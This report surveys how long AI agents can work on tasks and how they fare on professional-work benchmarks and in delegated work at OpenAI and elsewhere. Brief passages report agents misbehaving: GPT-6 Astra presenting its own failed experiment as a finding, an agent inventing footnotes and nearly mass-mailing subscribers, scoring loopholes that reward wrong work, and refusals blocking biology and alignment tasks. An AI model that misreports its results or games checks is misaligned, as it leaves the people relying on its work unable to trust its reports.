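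This estimate is based on only 15 tasks and changes a lot with the method. Tadepalli's range for k runs from 0.52, when the tail starts at one hour instead of four, to 1.87, when k is estimated from the programmers' actual times. With the low value, each doubling would bring only 30% of the remaining hours within reach, and 22% of all hours would be in tasks of more than 40 hours. With the high value, these figures would be 73% and 1%.

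There is also reason to suspect that k is lower than 1.31. In an exact Pareto distribution, the k for hours is one less than the k for the number of tasks, because a long task contributes more hours than a short one. When Tadepalli counts METR's tasks without weighting them by length, k is 1.74, which would imply a k of 0.74 for hours. The same calculation with GDPval's 1.34 gives 0.34, and each doubling would then bring only 21% of the remaining hours within reach. The most likely reason for the discrepancy is that METR has no timings above 18.5 hours, as Tadepalli acknowledges. Hours spent on longer tasks are missing from the data, which makes the tail look thinner than it is.

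### Where one task ends and the next begins

Nobody has directly observed how long tasks take across a whole economy. The American Time Use Survey has recorded how Americans spend their days for more than two decades, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found its categories too broad for individual work tasks. Anthropic has estimated task lengths from conversations with Claude, which cover only the work people chose to bring to a chatbot. Anthropic has also sorted its own research and development into 378 kinds of task and weighted them by staff time, but according to Tadepalli it published only the totals. A proper measurement would require workers in hundreds of occupations to record when they started and finished every task.

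They would also have to agree on what counts as one task, and O\*NET's descriptions are often too general to settle this. One example from the hackathon project is teaching economics, which could mean a whole semester's course or any of its parts, such as preparing a lecture, answering a question or marking an essay. The project's model estimates for another task, conducting research and publishing the findings, ranged from 40 hours to a year. Both answers are reasonable because the description fits a short article as well as a major study.

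Researchers often set where one task ends and the next begins, sometimes unintentionally. METR's two-hour limit for the programmers split some larger jobs into several smaller ones. Mertens and colleagues needed scenarios that fitted into about 150 words, which favours work that is easy to describe on its own.

The boundary also affects estimates based on O\*NET's frequencies. A novelist who works on the same book every day for a year might say that she writes fiction "daily". Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues would count this as one instance a day, each lasting at most seven hours, the length of their working day. The book would then count as about 250 tasks of a few hours each. If she answered "yearly or less" because she finishes one book a year, the same work would count as a single task of more than a thousand hours.

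Time shares depend much less on where task boundaries are drawn. If someone divides every report into two halves, she has twice as many tasks of half the length but spends the same total time on reports. Estimates of how much time actuaries spend on calculations can therefore be useful even if nobody agrees on where one calculation ends. But an agent's horizon limits the length of a single task, so the boundaries matter when estimating how much of that time it could take over.

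In the invented week, tasks of an hour or less fill 50% of the time. That share depends on how the work is divided into tasks, even when the worker does the same things at the same times. If each ten-hour task is a batch of ten unrelated one-hour jobs, they count as 20 separate tasks under METR's rule against easily divisible tasks, and the share rises to 100%. If instead each ten-hour task is a single task, but 40 of the 10-minute tasks are messages in two long negotiations, those messages count as two tasks of three hours and 20 minutes each, and the share falls to 33%.

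## Which professional tasks do agents finish to an acceptable standard?

Agents can now do many well-specified programming tasks, basic charts and some business documents well enough for a professional to accept the result. They still fail most freelance design projects, most office workflows that run across several programs, and nearly all research tasks that require judgement. Task length explains only part of this difference. Two tasks that would each take a person two hours can differ greatly in how much of the necessary information the agent receives and how easily someone can check the result.

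### Tests built from professional work

Most AI tests consist of exam questions or programming puzzles, but a few use work that someone would otherwise pay for. One of these is GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks. The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects, and its newest results appear in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 workflows that an agent has to carry out on a computer desktop. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tests agents on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly.

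| Test | Work, and typical human time | What the agent gets | Who judges | Bar for success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Documents, spreadsheets and similar work from 44 occupations; median 4 h | A full brief and reference files | Professionals in the same occupation | At least as good as a professional's version | Parity with professionals (GPT-5.2) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance design, architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web apps; median 11.5 h | The client's brief and files | Human evaluators | At least as good as the version a paid professional made | 15.8% of projects (Fable 5) |
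| OSWorld 2.0 | Professional and everyday computer workflows; median 1.6 h | A goal, with the details spread over files, emails and websites | Mostly automatic checks | The whole task completed | 20.6% of tasks (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | 11 tasks from a research organisation, from graphics to research plans | About what a new employee gets | Epoch, by the standards for its own staff | Every requirement met | 65% of requirements, no task up to standard (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) |

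According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval by February 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably overtaken them. OpenAI and Anthropic have released several stronger models since. Taken at face value, these results would mean that agents are as good as professionals at tasks with a median length of four hours. But on the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5, a much newer model than GPT-5.2, produced acceptable work for fewer than one project in six.

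In both tests, people compare the agent's work with a professional's, so the bar for success doesn't explain the difference. The freelance projects are longer, but their length isn't enough to explain it either. On METR's curve with b at 1, an agent that succeeded on half of four-hour tasks would succeed on 26% of 11.5-hour tasks, and Fable 5 ought to do better than that.

The kind of work is a more likely reason. A GDPval task comes with everything the agent needs to know, and the result is usually something to read. The freelance projects include 3D models, building plans and animation, so the agent has to notice when a roof looks wrong or a video jerks. About 46% of the first agents' failures on these projects involved work below professional quality, and about 36% involved incomplete or malformed files.

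Agents are improving quickly on these projects. The best one completed 2.5% of them when the index came out in late 2025. Since then, GPT-5.5 has reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3%, and Fable 5 15.8%. Some of the gain comes from better scaffolds, which the Center for AI Safety introduced along with the new models. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5 with versions 5.1 and 5.2, so the best agents of December 2026 would probably score higher than 15.8%.

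Delegation can save time even at a success rate of 15.8%. On an 11.5-hour project, it saves time on average if briefing the agent and checking its work take less than an hour and 49 minutes in total, even if every failure means starting again by hand. A client who can reject a bad animation after watching it once would save time, but an architect who has to check every measurement on a plan might not.

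Low scores can also reflect how a test's makers chose the tasks. On 1 November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test with 206 tasks from 14 specialised suppliers. The tasks cover 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 19.3%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. The best model on the day the test was released scored 12%. SemiAnalysis picked fields where the strongest models would be worth their price and left out others, such as government and real estate. The scores therefore reveal little about routine office work.

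Some of the failures on GDPx are refusals. Safety filters can stop the leading models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, and Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking that excludes those fields. The second ranking is probably better for judging how intelligent a model is, but a biologist deciding whether to delegate her work should use the full ranking, because she would still have to do any task the model refused.

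Another hard test, Agents' Last Exam, from Dawn Song's team at the University of California, Berkeley, covers 55 kinds of non-physical work. Claude Fable 5 scored zero on the test's hardest tier, according to Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier*.

### Office work across several programs

Much office work means carrying information between programs that don't share it. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent has to claim an expense for a user. It must follow a PDF tutorial for an old reimbursement website, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank accounts, and get employee details from an earlier report. It must also ask the user to resolve one inconsistency, and a new email changes the task while the agent is working.

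This task is hard because the agent has to find context that XLANG Lab put in its surroundings instead of its instructions, not because any of the work is intellectually difficult. The agent can look through files, old messages and 31 imitation websites, including a bank and a team chat. If a fact is in none of these places, the agent can ask a simulated user, a program that answers from a fixed set of information.

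Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the points. The scoring program awards points for about 27 intermediate results per task. Completed tasks earn full marks, so the agent must have earned about 43% of the points on the tasks it didn't complete. Those points are of little use to whoever delegated the task. For example, an accounts department will send back a claim for the wrong amount even if all the earlier steps were right.

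Agents failed because they forgot conditions in the instructions, missed messages that arrived while they worked, guessed when they should have asked, or submitted results without checking them. Few failures came from clicking errors. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes. They completed almost none of the longest workflows but still earned many of the points, as would be expected if a single uncorrected error is enough to fail a long task. Task length was an imperfect guide to whether agents would succeed, because they often failed tasks that people found easy.

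The tasks carefully imitate professional work but were not sampled from it. A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of them after learning each field from tutorials and documentation. The annotators had two people complete every task from start to finish, so none of the tasks is impossible.

The scores also predate the models of autumn 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on a different test, the model and updated software together finish computer tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure doesn't measure how often the results are right.

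A video game provides better evidence of progress. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a test in which models play the card game *Slay the Spire*, which requires long stretches of planning and accurate clicking. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra won 98%. At the hardest setting, the best model won 20%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. The game has fixed rules and shows the player nearly everything that matters, so it tests sustained play and accurate clicking more than the search for hidden facts that agents failed at on OSWorld 2.0.

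### How far other fields lag behind software

In July 2025, METR used nine existing tests to compare horizons in software with those in other fields. Where only an overall score was public, it assumed that success rates fell with task length as steeply as on its software tasks, and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. In software, science questions and competition mathematics, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software was growing much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

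The same method gives a rough updated estimate for computer use. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a revised version of the original OSWorld, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes. If all the tasks were that long, METR's average steepness would imply a 50% horizon of about 13 minutes. The model's score of 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, at 96 minutes a task, implies a horizon of about 20 minutes. The two estimates are reassuringly similar, given how different the tests are.

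METR estimated about 12 hours for the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6 on software tasks, which is 36 to 55 times as long as the computer-use estimate. Agents therefore seem to have improved about as fast at computer use as at software, so the gap is about as large as it was in 2025. This comparison is rough, because the 12-hour figure is uncertain enough that the true gap could be less than half as large or five times as large.

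The cause of the lag has changed, though. In the original OSWorld, inaccurate mouse clicks caused three quarters of the failures examined. Now agents lose track of a task over several hundred steps, a more general weakness that would also affect work without clicking.

In some fields, the length of a task hardly predicts whether a model can do it. Models answered questions about hour-long videos nearly as well as questions about short ones. On a set of freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant relation between a job's price and whether o1, an older OpenAI model, could do it.

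METR expects all of these tests to be easier than real work in the same field, because developers can readily train models on anything cheap to run and score. The tests also barely measure the main skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

### One organisation's own work

Epoch's experiment is closer to what an employer would want to know, because the agents had to meet the standards Epoch sets for its own staff. It grew out of a smaller attempt in February 2026, when Anson Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks trying to get agents to do them.

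Claude Code built a working copy of an interactive website for an economic model, but many of the copy's predictions were far from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data that Ho supplied. After two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, Ho still preferred to rewrite it from scratch. ChatGPT's agent was asked to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes Ho about two hours. It copied the main text to one site but made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the result to more than ten thousand subscribers.

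Ho thought there was a 5% chance that an agent would write such an article well enough by the end of 2026, and a 10% chance for each of the other two tasks. He finds writing the article easier than building the website, but he pointed out that good writing is harder to measure than working code, which makes it harder to train a model to write well.

For the larger version in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would have, and one attempt at each task, without help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues judged that Epoch would have rejected the work on every task, or asked for revisions, if an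 employee had submitted it.

An agent that scores 65% may leave much more or much less than 35% of the work to do. Suppose a research report has to meet 20 requirements and the agent's report meets 13. If the seven failures are wrong labels and missing links, an employee might fix them in half an hour. But if one of them is that the experiment doesn't answer the question, she has to run the experiment again and rewrite everything that depends on it.

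GPT-6 Astra made a mistake of this second kind. It set up a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them so little room to write that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the conclusions would have no reason to doubt them. Catching the error requires checking the experiment's setup, which takes much longer than reading the report.

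Agents did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required them to learn a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a chart with too much information, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. The agent could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

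Epoch no longer tests agents on making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. Removing such tasks makes the remaining results look worse than they would otherwise. If Epoch removes each task once an agent can do it, agents will fail all the remaining tasks, no matter how much of Epoch's work they have already taken over. The number of tasks removed may therefore become a better measure of progress than the score.

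In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for employees, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

Eleven tasks from one organisation are a small sample, and research about AI is an unusual line of work. The test was also stricter than most jobs because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while employees usually get comments on their first drafts. Ho's forty comments suggest that feedback wouldn't have brought the work of early 2026 agents up to an acceptable standard. It might help current agents more, since their first drafts are better.

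### Why passing the tests is not enough

Agents often have high success rates on programming tasks. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested 17 models on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a popular toolkit for building websites. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, or 92%. The median run took 5.4 minutes, and all 63 cost $75, or about $1.20 each. Three of the five failures were on the same task, and the agent succeeded in 97% of runs on the other 20 tasks.

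These results depend on automatic tests, and code can pass them without being good enough to use. METR first measured the difference in August 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the tests 38% of the time, but when METR reviewed it, none was ready for the project to adopt. Common problems were missing documentation, too few new tests, and code that was hard to read. METR estimated that fixing each passing solution would take 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a third of the time an experienced programmer needed for the whole task.

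In March 2026 METR published a larger study of SWE-bench Verified, the set of repairs to open-source programs. Maintainers of some of these programs reviewed repairs made by agents from 2024 and 2025. They would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. At that rate, an agent that passes the tests on 80% of tasks delivers usable code on only about 40%.

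The maintainers' verdict is somewhat harsh on the agents, because a human contributor whose repair is turned down would normally read the comments and try again, and the agents couldn't. Newer agents may also write tidier code. But an agent that gets better at passing tests can still be rejected for the same reasons. Tests check whether the program does the right thing in the cases somebody thought to include. Maintainers also want to be able to understand the code a year later, and they don't want the repair to break something that nobody tests.

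Even people who try hard find it difficult to write a test that only correct work can pass. XLANG Lab gives the example of finding the shortest walking route. If the scoring program checks only the places along the route, an agent can earn full credit for driving directions. The developers looked for such loopholes by hand and with coding agents, but most companies that delegate a task won't check that thoroughly.

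Progress may also be fastest on tasks that have tests. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a program can check for success immediately. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, but warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose results are harder to verify. A company that wants to delegate more could therefore try to make its results easier to check, as well as waiting for a stronger agent.

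### Tasks that call for judgement

Some work has no test, and people recognise a good result only when an expert looks at it or when it proves useful months later. Agents may be weak at this kind of work, judging by METR's earlier results. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. METR couldn't find an upper limit to the model's abilities with these tasks. But on a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. METR concluded that it was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

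METR added tasks of this kind in its November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR to use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments in September, as one of the five tasks in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

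The designs are improving, though. METR rated those by recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier it had rated models "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar means a competent attempt and METR needs a better design than that before it will spend researchers' time on a new test. Many employers likewise distinguish between an employee's adequate proposal and one they decide to fund.

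These results come from very few tasks, so it is hard to predict how quickly agents will improve, as Faisal notes. Expert opinion is also noisy, since two good researchers may disagree about which experiment is worth running. But Epoch also found that agents had more trouble designing informative experiments than writing code. OpenAI has reported a similar gap between the tasks in METR's original suite and the work its employees hand to agents.

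A lack of judgement does more harm in delegated work than in a conversation. A researcher can ignore a weak experiment that a chatbot suggests and lose only a minute. But if an agent chooses the experiment, runs it and writes it up, she doesn't find out that it was weak until the end, and to recognise this she may need to know the subject as well as if she had done the work herself.

### Which tasks to hand over

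The table sorts kinds of work by how easily someone can check the results, then by length. Lengths marked "est." are rough guesses, and the others come from the tests or from earlier estimates.

| Checking the result | Human time | Kind of work | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: a glance or automatic tests | Under 1 h (est.) | Basic chart from supplied data | Usually acceptable on the first try, according to Hong and colleagues | Delegate |
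| Easy | Up to a few hours (est.) | Well-specified change to a website's code | 58 of 63 runs solved, according to Kryukov and Petrov | Delegate |
| Easy | Weeks or months | Program with a complete set of tests, such as a compiler | Agents had built one by February 2026, with flaws | Delegate if the tests cover everything that matters |
| Moderate: someone who knows the work has to go through it | About 1 h (est.) | Repair to a program that others maintain | Maintainers would turn down about half of the repairs that pass tests | A person finishes it |
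| Moderate | 1 to 2 h | Expense claims and other workflows across several programs | 20.6% completed on OSWorld 2.0 | Agents still fail |
| Moderate | About 4 h | Business document with a complete brief | Parity with professionals on GDPval | Delegate, with an expert's check |
| Moderate | Hours to days (est.) | Data analysis, interactive data tools, short research reports | The best agents met 65% of Epoch's requirements across all its tasks | A person finishes it |
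| Hard: the result needs expert or artistic judgement | About 11.5 h | Freelance design, architecture, video and audio | 15.8% of all Remote Labor Index projects acceptable | Agents still fail |
| Hard | Days (est.) | Designing experiments and tests of AI systems | METR's staff found none of the designs useful | Agents still fail |
| Hard | Several weeks | Open-ended research project | Probably beyond Claude Mythos 5, according to METR | Agents still fail |

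## What happens when people delegate tasks of different lengths?

In October 2026, agents at OpenAI finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them, and 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, without anyone having to step in. The researchers delegated these tasks because they needed the results, not to test the agents. But OpenAI sells the agents, its staff know them unusually well, and it doesn't limit how much staff can use them, so most other employers would probably do worse at first.

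### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI published these estimates on 18 November in a report on how agents are speeding up its research. In March, the agents had finished only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

A rough calculation converts these rates to METR's 50% horizons, assuming that typical tasks in the two bands take three and six hours. METR's curve passes through both October rates when the horizon is about two hours and 20 minutes. The same calculation gives just under an hour for March. Both estimates are uncertain because each month has only two success rates, and the March horizon is well below the range of task lengths measured. Still, the October horizon is only about a seventeenth of the 40 hours that the press reported for METR's tests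 in November.

Part of the gap arises because OpenAI's measure counts only tasks that the agent finished without intervention. If a researcher spends one minute telling the agent to use a different dataset, the task no longer counts. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data involved an intervention, so the total success rate must have been more than twice the rate without help. If that proportion was the same in March and October, people and agents together finished more than 26% of these tasks in March and more than 70% in October, although the agents probably needed less help by October.

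Even without help, the agent finishes often enough to make delegating many tasks worthwhile. The table shows how long a researcher could spend on briefing and checking before it would have been faster to do the task herself, assuming she starts over by hand whenever the agent doesn't finish alone.

| Task length | Finished alone in March | Time available for briefing and checking | Finished alone in October | Time available for briefing and checking |
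|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 h | 23% | 41 min | 46% | 83 min |
| 6 h | 13% | 47 min | 35% | 126 min |

In March, delegating a six-hour task left hardly more time for briefing and checking than delegating a three-hour one. By October, the difference was 43 minutes. Longer tasks therefore became more attractive to delegate, even though agents still failed at them more often than at shorter ones.

The kind of task made a bigger difference than its length. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code. Monitoring a training run means watching for faults in the long computation that produces a model. Inference and serving code runs the finished model and delivers its answers to users. Going by how much success fell between the two October bands, length alone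 could explain the gap only if the coding tasks were about 40 times as long as the monitoring tasks.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the lower figure as agents failing 75% of the time. That is probably too harsh, because EconoTimes presents these as rates of success without human help, so the 75% would include tasks that an agent finished after somebody corrected it.

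### How OpenAI classified length and success

Nobody did these tasks by hand, so OpenAI had to estimate how long a person would have taken. To find out how each task ended, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts other agents' work, for the September analysis. It included only tasks for which it could find evidence of the true outcome. It also dropped any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users from its graph of success over time.

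Excluding tasks with uncertain outcomes can distort the success rates. If 40 out of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 40 clearly failed and 20 were impossible to classify, the reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The unclassified tasks are also unlikely to be a random sample, because it is much harder to check whether an analysis is right than whether a program runs. Since agents tend to do worse on work that is hard to check, the reported rates are more likely to be too high than too low.

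OpenAI also warned that the mix of tasks changed between March and October. The Rundown AI notes that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the improvement. For example, suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% for monitoring tasks and 25% for serving tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the tasks researchers delegate, and the rest are serving tasks, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%.

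There is some evidence of such a shift. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposed Epoch AI's list of the kinds of work involved in AI research as a way to track automation, and in September OpenAI used the list to sort its agents' output. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, the latter being the kind of work with the 79% success rate. The agents may still have improved. Within each category, the shift could also have gone the other way, with researchers delegating harder monitoring and coding tasks as they came to trust the agents more.

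### What other people ask agents to do

For people outside OpenAI, the best evidence on delegated task lengths covers what they request. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed use of Codex, OpenAI's agent, up to June 2026. They compared people with personal accounts, people whose organisations pay for their accounts, and OpenAI's workers.

The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, but delegation was still unusual. Fewer than 1% of individuals who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days had used Codex. The share was 17.3% in organisations, and nearly everyone at OpenAI used Codex.

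Adoption also depended heavily on the job. Codex produced 26.8% of the text that the average engineer in an outside organisation got from the two products, compared with 1.9% for the average person in a legal role. Codex's share of the text that all legal workers got, taken together, was higher, at 17.6%, because a few of them delegated a great deal while most delegated little or nothing.

Johnston and colleagues estimated task length by asking a small language model, GPT-5 mini, how many minutes of hands-on work each request would take an experienced person without AI, excluding waiting time, approvals and the agent's own runtime. The requests came from a random 0.1% of individual accounts, limited to people who let OpenAI train models on their data.

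Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of these users who requested at least one task of an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. The share who requested at least one task of eight hours or more rose twelvefold, from 2.1% to 25.6%. The paper's summary gives a "nearly tenfold" rise because it counts from the start of 2026.

A user counts after making just one such request in a month, so the share of users could rise just because people use Codex more. If every request had the same small chance of being for an eight-hour task, users would have needed to send about 14 times as many requests in May as in December to produce the whole increase. For tasks of an hour or more, 2.8 times as many would have been enough. More frequent use might explain much of the rise in one-hour requests, but the rise in eight-hour requests very likely reflects a change in what people ask for.

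The length estimates are rough, and OpenAI calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact". Johnston and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 puzzles from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Its estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty ratings, so they evidently separate easy tasks from hard ones. But the puzzles are self-contained and take a good contestant far less than a day, so they can't show whether an "eight-hour" request would take someone eight hours.

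Johnston and colleagues counted the tasks people submitted but did not measure how many ended in an acceptable result. A person can type "build me an app that plans my meals and orders the food" in ten seconds, but a programmer might need weeks to build it. Even OpenAI's researchers, with newer agents and much more practice, had to step in or give up on most four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so many of the eight-hour requests that individuals sent in May probably came back unfinished or needed a lot of correction.

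Codex began as a tool for programmers, but non-developers are now its fastest-growing group of users. According to OpenAI, their number grew 137-fold among individuals and 189-fold in organisations between August 2025 and early June 2026, both from a low base. Johnston and colleagues classified users by their most common kind of request, so someone who most often asked Codex to write documents, analyse spreadsheets or plan a holiday counted as a non-developer.

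In all three populations, though, the most common tasks were software work, such as writing and testing code, explaining how a program works, and setting up the systems it runs on. Use was broadest at OpenAI, where people also delegated research, planning, recruiting and sales work. Even there, more than a quarter of what business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding, so growth in non-developer users doesn't translate directly into more delegated office work.

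### Why steering makes longer tasks possible

The first message in a Codex conversation is more than twice as likely as the fourth to contain a request for work that would take a person over an hour. People seem to hand over the bulk of a job at once and then send smaller requests to refine it. Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude and was last updated in June 2026, distinguishes this kind of collaboration from delegation. The difference matters when comparing task lengths because the same model can complete much longer tasks if someone steers it.

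Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of getting each hour's worth of work right, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. If nobody checks its work, as when a company's software sends a model a request and uses the answer automatically, the agent completes a three-hour task 51% of the time. If a person checks the work after each hour's worth, catches three out of four errors and gets the agent to fix them, the hourly success rate rises to 95%, and the agent completes the task 86% of the time. The task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from about three hours to more than 13.

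If the person spends ten minutes each time she looks at the work, a 13-hour task takes up more than two hours of her time, and she has to be available throughout. A long task that someone completes in a chat is therefore weaker evidence that work can be delegated than an equally long task that an agent completes alone.

Chats can also look more successful than they are. People may give up after a poor first answer, so the conversations that grow long are mostly the ones that were going well. But a program that sends automatic requests keeps sending them even if the last answer was poor.

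### How many hours people save

An agent that completes an eight-hour task may not save anyone eight hours. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) describes people using AI for tasks outside their usual occupation. If a recruiter has an agent write a program that would take an engineer three hours, the estimated human time is three hours. But she couldn't have written it herself, and without the agent she might have kept copying names by hand for ten minutes a week. The program may be very useful to her, but its value has little to do with how long an engineer would take to write it.

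The most direct way to measure time savings is to decide at random whether a person may use AI on each task and compare how long the tasks take. METR did this in early 2025 with experienced open-source programmers, who took about 20% longer when they could use AI tools, though the tools from that time are now long out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers, but Becker, Rush and colleagues concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that it no longer gave a reliable answer.

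The main problem was that more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who gain the most from AI have the most reason to refuse. Suppose AI saves five developers half their time and another five a tenth, an average saving of 30%. If four of the first five refuse, the average among the remaining six is 17%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. When a developer had several agents working on different tasks at once, her time on any one task was hard to measure.

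METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids some of these problems. Every participant worked on speeding up the same script for fine-tuning (further training) an existing model. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI. Each participant had eight hours, not counting time when only the agent was working.

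People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. This measure of the human hours needed for a given result is close to what someone deciding what to delegate wants to know, but it compares two models and doesn't show how much faster people are than without AI. People with Fable 5 would be 3.6 times as fast as people without AI if Opus 4.6 had already doubled people's speed, but only 1.8 times as fast if Opus 4.6 had been no help. The pilot also used only one task, which suits agents well because anyone can check a script's speed by running it.

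The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI surveyed 101 people about how much they value their agents, and the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If respondents thought the smaller team with agents would get as much done as the full team without them, they were estimating that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, so nobody had to manage with the smaller team.

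Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the same employees produced more after they adopted new AI tools. Across the company, each person wrote more code, each salesperson closed more sales and the staff processed more contracts. But agent runtime grew far more than anyone's output could. By August, agents that employees worked with interactively ran for six hours for every hour an employee worked. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's average in October was similar, at 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day.

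Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read all the output of their own agents. In a 40-hour week, the agents would have to save them 20 hours just to make up for the reading. In practice, employees build tools that show them what their agents are doing, and they monitor the process instead of reading every result. This takes less time, but they may miss more errors.

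### The tasks nobody hands over

All the success rates in this section are for tasks that people chose to delegate, and people delegate what they expect to work. Suppose a researcher has 100 tasks of four to eight hours in a year. She gives agents the 40 that look most suitable, and they finish 14 without help, a success rate of 35%. If they would have finished only 5% of the other 60, their success rate on all 100 would be 17%. She couldn't learn this from her agents' records, because she never gave them the other 60.

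People probably keep a different kind of work for themselves than they delegate. In OpenAI's September data, very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, although deciding what to work on is an important part of research. Researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. People may therefore soon start delegating some of the work they now keep, which could lower success rates for a while even if the agents were improving.

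People's choice of tasks can also make agents look worse. OpenAI's researchers don't pay for their agents, so they can try tasks that are unlikely to succeed. At list prices, the median researcher's use would have cost $2,400 a day in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Someone who had to pay that much would delegate only the tasks most likely to succeed, and would see a higher success rate with the same agents.

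To avoid this problem, a measure has to count all the work, including what people did themselves. Anthropic's index of its own research, which weights tasks by staff time, comes closer to this than success rates do. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. "Leading" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised, which is less than full delegation. The index also relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

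### What this means for one-hour tasks

In December 2025, about 65% of the individual Codex users in the sample sent no request for a task of an hour or more. By May, that share had fallen to 30%. These people evidently found short tasks worth delegating, which counts against the claim that an agent limited to tasks of less than an hour would be of little use. But most of them were probably doing software work, where an agent can read the code and run the tests. Also, 99% of the people who used OpenAI's products used only ChatGPT, and they may have had no short tasks worth delegating or may never have tried.

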